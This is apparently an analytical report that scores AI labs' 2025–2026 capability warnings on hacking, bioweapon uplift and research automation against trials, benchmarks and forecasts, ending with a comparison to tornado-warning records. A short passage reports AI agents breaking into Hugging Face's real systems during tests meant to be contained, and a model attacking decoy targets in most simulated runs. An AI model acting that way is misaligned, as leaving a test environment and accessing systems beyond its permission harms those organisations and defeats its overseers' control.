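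Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unreported flaws. The working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system came from separate tests led by experts. OpenAI ran at least some of these tests with the wider permissions it gives to approved defenders but not to ordinary users.

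That is strong evidence of ability against a few very well-defended targets, though not clearly against "many". The individual facts are also much easier to check than anything in the biology record. OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can tell whether the flaws are real without relying on OpenAI's opinion of its model.

The step from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took 25 days. The 27 days between the August announcement and Astra's release matter more to people defending computer systems, because outsiders couldn't use the model until its release.

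The September finding also implies that a model had reached High, because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself has removed a bottleneck to hacking at scale. If OpenAI was right about GPT-5.2-Codex in December and about Astra in September, some model crossed the High threshold between those dates, at most 287 days after the November warning. A reader who took "near future" to mean within a year can count that warning as correct without deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High. There is no comparable finding for biology.

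### Google's alerts and Anthropic's restricted release

Google DeepMind reported in spring 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for hacking. Later models also reached it, but in November Google still placed Gemini 3 Pro below the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Under the strict rule, each alert counted as a failed warning when the next assessment found no crossing. It is fairer to treat the alerts as one mistake about timing, because if a model scores above a fixed threshold, its successors usually will too. After the first alert, readers learn little from later ones about how much of the safety buffer is left. They would learn more if Google published the distance from the CCL at each assessment.

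In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems first. The decision was about a model that already existed, so it can't be scored as a prediction that a future model would cross a threshold. Holding back a product costs a company sales, which makes the judgement behind it more believable than a label alone, although scarcity can also bring publicity. The flaws that those organisations confirm and repair are evidence about the model's ability, but they can't show whether restricting access prevented any attacks.

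### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, AI models also entered real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that models below the Critical threshold could break into at least one real company without anyone asking them to, but it doesn't bear on that threshold itself. How much it supports the warnings about the High threshold depends on how well defended the company's systems were.

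Besides ability, such incidents depend on whether a model tries to leave the test and whether the barriers around it fail. OpenAI later simulated the situation with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. Counting break-ins would therefore wrongly rank Sol above Astra in capability.

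### The cyber ledger

The table uses the same outcome codes as the biology ledger, and reads "near future" as a year.

| Issuer and date | Wording | Implied window | Outcome code | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from spring 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Until the next assessment | Rejected, through November 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, 18 November 2025 | High "in the near future" | No end date | Precaution in February 2026, confirmed by September | 79 days to the precaution |
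| OpenAI, 10 December 2025 | Planning "as though each new model could reach" High | Each new model | Not a forecast | 57 days to the precaution |
| OpenAI, 18 December 2025 | Same as November | No end date | Same as November | 49 days to the precaution |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Critical cannot be ruled out | No end date | Confirmed | 25 days |
| OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | Astra "may meet" Critical | No end date | Confirmed | 14 days |

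OpenAI's five entries concern two crossings, and both happened. This record is better and clearer than the one in biology. Testers can repeat a hacking test many times a day without endangering anyone, and they can switch to newly discovered flaws when the old ones leak into training data. A laboratory study with novices takes months and can only use harmless stand-ins for a weapon. But OpenAI made both the forecasts and the findings, so an error in how it understands "hardened" or "many" would affect both.

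The clearer outcome makes some difference to the score. If "near future" again means an 80% chance within a year, spread evenly, OpenAI's forecast gave a 59% chance of a crossing between 18 December and 1 September, compared with 43% for the baseline of 20% a quarter. A stake of 1 bet on OpenAI's forecast would have grown to about 1.4. In biology the two forecasts scored the same because the interval in which the crossing might have happened was so long.

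The August warning used the phrase "cannot rule out" without giving a probability, so its accuracy depends heavily on what that phrase meant. The baseline gives about a 6% chance of a crossing in any 25 days. OpenAI did about eight times better than the baseline if the phrase meant 50%, but three times worse if it meant 2%, which the words also allow.

Comparing the warnings with a simple trend is a harder test, and the November warning probably failed it. Capture-the-flag scores had risen 49 points in three months, and at that rate they would have reached 100% in early January. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which score corresponded to High, but it couldn't be above 100%, so anyone extending the trend would have expected a model to reach High by then. OpenAI took its precaution a month after that, and its warning had given no date. The trend wasn't reliable either, since Cyber Range scores fell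 in December and Irregular found no improvement in the autumn. The published scores were probably still more useful to readers than the warning that accompanied them.

The August warning was based on tests of a model that outsiders had never seen, so it contained information they could not have inferred from public trends. That makes it valuable as an early disclosure, but weaker evidence that OpenAI can forecast, since the company had already begun testing the model.

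### Thresholds on a smooth curve

AI help with research can increase gradually, whereas an exploit either works or fails. A model writes a little more of the code each month, and a company may be doing research twice as fast before people agree that anything has been automated. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is a model equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer".

OpenAI has been more willing to rule out a threshold crossing in automated AI research than in biology or hacking. It found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had made modest gains but fell short of the High threshold, and it said it could "rule out High" for GPT-5.3-Codex based on its tests. One of those tests used 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, which moved up a level in hacking, did slightly worse on these problems than GPT-5.2-Codex.

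Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined that part of Anthropic's risk report in May and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A scorer should therefore hesitate to code the case as a firm rejection, although these criticisms do not show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

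METR then worked inside Anthropic to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the closest thing so far to an outside finding on research automation. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

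Outsiders can't check the finding, though, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if progress is twice as fast, that doesn't show how near the danger is. In 2025, METR was looking for AI that made researchers more than ten times faster. Progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so researchers could be much more than twice as fast, and closer to METR's mark, when progress has only doubled.

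### Measuring the length of tasks

The best public measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its success rate to how long people took, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long a model can work alone. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less.

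| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model then measured | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

The first figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The last comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

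Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given a horizon of about six hours by November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR measured. A doubling time of four months would have given just under 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of trend. There were early signs of faster growth. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* pointed out that four models released in 2025 each arrived one to three months ahead of the seven-month trend. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar acceleration in several other measures, beginning around the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress might have sped up less on work whose results are hard to check.

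METR also made one of the most precise forecasts in this record, and it was reassuring. In November 2025, it judged that unless the trend broke, further development was unlikely to produce a 20-hour horizon within six months. It also argued that even 20 hours would be too short for the dangers it was assessing, which were a tenfold speed-up of research and a model that could keep itself running outside human control. METR called the extrapolation behind the forecast "aggressive", and the arithmetic supports that description. The horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes, and even starting from 350 minutes and doubling every four months gives only 16.5 hours after six months.

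This forecast had a number, a window and a named measure, but it still can't be scored cleanly because METR ran out of hard enough tasks before the deadline. On 8 May 2026, days before the window closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Even below that limit, the longest tasks were less reliable. When METR enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the others (METR, 2026).

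Wide margins of error make it uncertain when a fast-rising capability crossed a threshold. The range from 75 to 350 minutes covers a little over two doublings, or about eight months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Two careful people could therefore look at the same measurement and date a crossing eight months apart.

The time horizon also covers only part of what researchers do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A threshold that requires good research judgement could therefore be much further away than the horizon suggests, or the missing skill could matter less than people expect. We can't tell which from the time horizon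 alone.

### The automated research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was aiming for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Reports differed on how confident they were. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman calling the first date "plausible". The Information described it as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki, and Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) describes progress towards a plan.

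On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal and the definition and then judged its own success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces an OpenAI chart showing every category of research activity rising since the start of the year. Rising use is consistent with a capable intern, but people also use a tool more when it gets cheaper or when their employer encourages it.

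Another reason not to give OpenAI much credit as a forecaster is that it can influence whether it meets its own goal. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI had redirected its research effort towards the project. If progress is slow, the company can add people and computing power, or settle for a more modest version of an intern.

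Suppose a company that forecasts well would meet such a goal 90% of the time, and one that forecasts badly, but can work hard toward the goal and define what counts as meeting it, would meet it 80% of the time. Success then multiplies the odds that the company forecasts well by only 1.125. If neither company could influence the outcome, and the bad forecaster was right 40% of the time, the same success would multiply the odds by 2.25. In the first case, missing the goal would have been more informative than meeting it, because it would have halved the odds.

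OpenAI's goal was also close to what a public trend implied. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was about two and a quarter hours. Doubling every four months gives about 22 hours by September 2026, or nearly three working days, roughly the "few days" of a researcher's time in the goal. The slower trend, doubling every seven months, gives about eight hours. OpenAI may have had real knowledge of which trend was right, but an outsider who favored the faster trend on METR's chart could have named the same month.

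An intern is also well below the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold, so the September announcement doesn't confirm that the threshold was crossed. The March 2028 date for a full AI researcher is still pending.

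## Checking warnings against trials and expert surveys

Companies settled most of the warnings of 2025 and 2026 by their own judgement. An uplift trial depends less on the company's judgement because it compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The largest laboratory trial so far tested models from the generation covered by the 2025 biology warnings and found no significant benefit. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and companies had released newer models before the results came out.

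In surveys, forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on tests and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

### Trials with plans and test questions

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance with ordinary tools. A ratio of 2 means people do twice as well with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, to see whether the person using it contributes anything.

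OpenAI ran an early trial in 2024 with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students. They researched tasks involved in creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. The ratio of 1.15 was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced the difference. The research organisation RAND also found no significant effect when 15 teams planned attacks, some using models from the summer of 2023.

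Anthropic's trials found larger effects. Here are the ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues collected from its reports:

| Model | Weapons acquisition plan, first trial | Weapons acquisition plan, later trial | Virus reconstruction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 (significant) | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 1.7 (not significant) | |
| Claude Opus 4 | | 2.5 (significant) | 1.82 |
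| Claude Opus 4.5 | | | 1.97 |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stronger safeguards. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 in two trials with the same kind of task, so changing the participants or graders may move the ratio almost as much as a new model does. Vaccaro and colleagues list no sample sizes for these trials. The ratio also compares plan scores rather than rates of successful attacks, and a plan can earn most of the marks but still contain a mistake that would make the attack fail.

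Amazon's trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding beforehand who counts as a non-expert, what a plan must cover and how much improvement matters. One group planned an attack with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model matched the standard of expert instruction, but that isn't uplift if people can do about as well with a search engine. Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons.

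Comparing each new model with other recent models can hide a gradual increase in how much they help users. In a small trial, the AI company Reflection compared novices using its new model with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, and found no statistically significant difference (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to measure the extra risk from one release. But if each new model helped people 20% more than the one before, four releases would roughly double the help, and small trials could miss every increase. OpenAI's High threshold avoids this problem by always using the tools of 2021 as the comparison.

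The clearest gains come from tests on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on questions and coding tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

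Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 61% against 42% on one set of laboratory questions, so the novices weren't making full use of the models. On one virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the models made no significant difference. Much of the models' help on other tasks may therefore have been in finding the right information, although some refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the virology result.

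### Novices in a laboratory

The trial that most closely matches the threat described in the biology warnings ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, starting eight days after OpenAI's June warning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests.

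Participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people with only the internet (6.6%) and four with models (5.2%) completed all three.

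Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
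| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

People with access to models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

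The trial was more independent than the companies' own studies. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, so nobody could choose a more convenient one afterwards.

### What a null result shows

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters and with models more than doubling it. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome.

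Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would show no significant difference about 95% of the time if models had no effect, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds. So a reader who hears only that there was "no significant difference" should multiply the odds favoring no effect over a doubling by about 1.5, and the odds favoring no effect over a tripling by 3.5.

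The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase, and then checking whether the result rules it out. A fivefold increase would have produced about 25 successes among the people with models, but there were four. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" help and Anthropic's to significant help, and neither word makes clear whether a doubling would count.

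The harmless tasks could bias the result in either direction. Participants received all the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The trial also measured the average novice, but the danger may come from a few unusually capable or persistent people.

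The models were also weaker than those of 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had chosen the right pieces of DNA but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most failed for lack of practical skill. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

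The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. A trial with 2026 models could well find more uplift, but this reanalysis can't replace one.

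These results make it less likely that a model had crossed a threshold for helping novices by mid-2025, but they don't settle whether the 2025 warnings were right. Participants could switch between models, so the trial didn't measure the effect of Claude Opus 4 alone. The list of models doesn't include ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions should therefore still be scored both ways.

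### Tests that models outgrow

When models still did worse than experts on biology tests, companies could use the scores to help rule out danger, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide a novice through the work. That argument no longer works. METR (2026), one of whose staff helped run the laboratory trial, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

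A score above the experts' doesn't prove a warning right, though. Experts notice when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next, while a novice may not, and a written test doesn't measure skill with the equipment. In the trial, the group with access to o3 did no better on the main measure. A benchmark can therefore help reject a warning while scores are low, but it can't confirm one when they are high. Once every new model scores above the experts, the benchmark can do neither, and more warnings end without a clear outcome.

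Harder tests can make it possible to rule out danger again for a while. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could design complete experiments for assembling DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% and failed to solve 14 of 50 protocols even with ten attempts per task. Models can therefore avoid the mistakes of 2025 on a simplified task and still be unreliable at planning the whole job.

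OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes another test, which the company built from 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary laboratory work.

These tests will probably become too easy for models as well, since most biology benchmarks have lasted only months. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* notes that benchmark results have improved markedly, but that it remains unclear what they mean for actual risk to society. For a benchmark to help settle whether a warning was right, researchers would have to compare its scores with how well people do in trials.

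### Results that come too late

The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results came out 237 days later, on 18 February 2026. Every lead time in the biology ledger was shorter. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. According to METR, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

A late trial result can still help to score an old warning, as long as the scorer applies it only to the models that participants used. It helps little in deciding whether to release a new model. If a trial of 2025 models finds no effect, a company can't assume the same of its 2026 model. If the trial finds a large effect, people have already been using the 2025 models for months.

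METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for the models released in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. METR sees a shortage of skilled people as the main obstacle. Later trials should be faster to set up and easier to interpret, because researchers now know that only about 7% of novices succeed without models.

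The proposal also depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. A company can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before it releases a model for download.

### Predicting uplift from cheaper tests

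To avoid a new trial for every model, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would take the models used in past trials and fit an equation relating each model's uplift to its scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. When a new model comes out, the company enters the model's scores. It runs a full trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passes a limit set in advance.

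Suppose past trials found a ratio of 1.2 for a model scoring 40% on one benchmark and 1.6 for a model scoring 60%. A straight line with a constant term, fitted to those points, predicts 2.0 for a model scoring 80% and 2.4 for a model scoring 100%. It also predicts 2.4 for every stronger model, because no score can exceed 100%. Benchmarks that models have outgrown are therefore as much of a problem for this method as for companies' own judgements.

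The proposal also needs far more data. The paper's table of past trials has nine ratios, seven of them from Anthropic, and the trials used different tasks and scoring. METR notes that many benchmark scores rise and fall together across subjects, which makes it hard to tell which ones predict uplift. An equation with several benchmarks could fit the nine results closely and still predict a new trial's result incorrectly.

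It is also difficult to infer uplift on a dangerous task from uplift on a harmless one. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a harmless stand-in if uplift on it predicts uplift on similar tasks well enough. They suggest in one place that it should explain at least 25% of the variation, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. The lower standard seems too weak for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Researchers can check either standard only on tasks they are allowed to run.

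A fair test would be to publish a prediction, with a margin of error, before the next laboratory trial starts. The prediction should be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming the same uplift as in the last trial. It should also be based on laboratory trials, because an equation fitted to the computer-based results of Zhang and colleagues would have predicted that much the same models would give a large benefit in the laboratory.

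### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to forecast them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

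| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in both groups. A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the people with models, but there were four. The two median forecasts for the whole sample imply that models multiply a novice's chances by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial can't show that the forecasters were wrong about that effect.

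After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that human action would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low because newer models have corrected earlier mistakes, but only another trial can show whether they are.

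For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute had earlier surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By early 2025, o3 already outscored most individual virologists on questions of that kind.

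Nobody will be able to check these estimates against events for a long time. Twenty years without such an epidemic would have a 94% probability at an annual risk of 0.3% and a 74% probability at 1.5%. The estimates show how seriously experts take a high test score, but they aren't evidence that such a score raises the risk fivefold.

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Superforecasters underestimated this progress more than subject experts did, but they came closest to the right answer in the laboratory trial,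 so neither group has been reliably better at forecasting AI.

Fewer of these errors are independent than it seems. Scores on the three benchmarks rose together as models improved in general, and all 77 forecasts about the laboratory concerned one trial. The institute's ongoing expert panel should eventually provide a longer record, but repeated forecasts about the same ability will overlap, so scorers will have to treat them as they would a company's repeated warnings.

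The forecasting record supports early warnings about test scores. People who waited for a consensus in 2022 would have prepared too late for the scores of 2025. But the biology warnings of 2025 used rising scores to predict that novices would soon get dangerous help, and forecasters who expected substantial help in the laboratory overestimated the result. Only one large laboratory trial has tested the link between scores and help to novices, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

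## Long records of repeated warnings in other fields

The AI warnings of 2025 and 2026 are too few to show how a warning system performs over many years. Warnings about tornadoes, financial crises and terrorism have longer records. Tornado forecasters have tried to cut false alarms and have seen the drawbacks of doing so, economists have had to score signals whose time windows overlap, and the US government kept a terrorism alert in effect almost continuously.

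### Tornado warnings since 1986

The United States has about 1,400 tornadoes a year, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Commerce Department's inspector general. The National Weather Service compares the time of each warning with the time the tornado touched down. The agency has changed its definitions over the years, so *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) recalculates the record with one set of definitions.

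| Year | Tornadoes with advance warning | Warning came after touchdown | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1996 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| 2006 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

Between 1986 and 2011, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from 26% to 70%, but the mean lead time for those tornadoes stayed at about 19 minutes. The agency's official average lead time still rose, because until 2007 the agency counted every tornado without advance warning as having a lead time of zero. By that method, the average was about 5 minutes in 1986 (26% of 18.8) and about 13 minutes in 2011 (70% of 18.8). Someone looking only at the official figure would have thought that warnings were coming much earlier.

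The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* reports that 76%, 74% and 77% of tornado warnings were false alarms in fiscal years 2003, 2004 and 2005. When the agency was missing its 2005 target, it explained that, with the methods it had, catching more tornadoes meant more false alarms. It added that emergency managers and the media found this tolerable in return for longer lead times and fewer missed tornadoes.

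Opinion changed after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in the spring of 2011 and inquiries called for fewer false alarms. In 2012 the false alarm ratio fell, but so did the hit rate and the lead time. From 2013 to 2016 only about half of tornadoes had advance warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that the national lead time had dropped from 15 minutes in 2011 to eight in 2015. It quoted James Spann, a television meteorologist in Alabama, who said he was happy to lose a little lead time if false alarms came down.

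Brooks and Correia argue that forecasters had not become less skilful. In their account, a forecaster issues a tornado warning when the evidence passes a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces both false alarms and correct warnings, whereas a loss of skill would mean fewer correct warnings for the same number of false alarms. The figures for 2012 to 2016 fit a higher cut-off at the same level of skill. Forecasters had not been under the same pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, which hardly changed in 2012.

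This is persuasive, but it depends on how often forecasters considered a warning and rightly decided against it, which nobody records. Brooks and Correia assumed that one in ten of the situations forecasters considered produced a tornado, and they say this choice affects the size of the results but not the pattern. The record of AI warnings also lacks a count of warnings that were considered and rightly withheld.

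Fewer false alarms came with many more missed tornadoes. Brooks and Correia estimate that, under the conditions of 2008 to 2011, reducing the false alarm ratio by one percentage point would reduce the hit rate by about two points. A five-point cut would leave about 140 more tornadoes a year without advance warning. Most of these would be weak, since the hit rate fell furthest for the weakest tornadoes. The shorter lead times may have mattered less than the extra misses, because earlier research had found that lead times beyond 15 minutes saved few additional lives.

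The agency aims for a hit rate of at least 72%, a lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. An agency can always meet a false alarm target by warning less often. Bewley and colleagues found that this one had met its false alarm target in nine of 12 years but had met neither of the other two targets since 2011.

Lead time is also easy to overstate. In December 2022, forecasters in the Dallas–Fort Worth area issued a warning seven minutes after a tornado had touched down, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes. Since 2007 the agency has divided each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged their lead times. This tornado had 17 segments. The seven before the warning count as zero, and the other ten have lead times of zero to nine minutes, for a total of 45 minutes and an average of 2.65. The public website still described lead time as the gap between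 the warning and the tornado, which made the agency's performance look about 12% better than it was.

If Astra already had the ability when the first warning came out, saying that OpenAI gave 25 days of notice would be the same kind of overstatement.

### Do false alarms stop people from taking shelter?

The campaign against false alarms was based on the assumption that people stop responding to warnings that often turn out wrong. Three studies looked for this effect among people who live where tornadoes are common, and their results conflict.

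*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used differences in the false alarm ratio across the country to explain tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. They asked what people had done and how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked 4,162 people in 12 south-eastern states similar questions in four online surveys.

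| Study | What it measured | Where the actual ratio was higher | Among people who thought the ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries, nationwide | More casualties | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Action after a recent event, 17 areas | Less action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Action people remembered taking, south-eastern states | No clear difference | More action |

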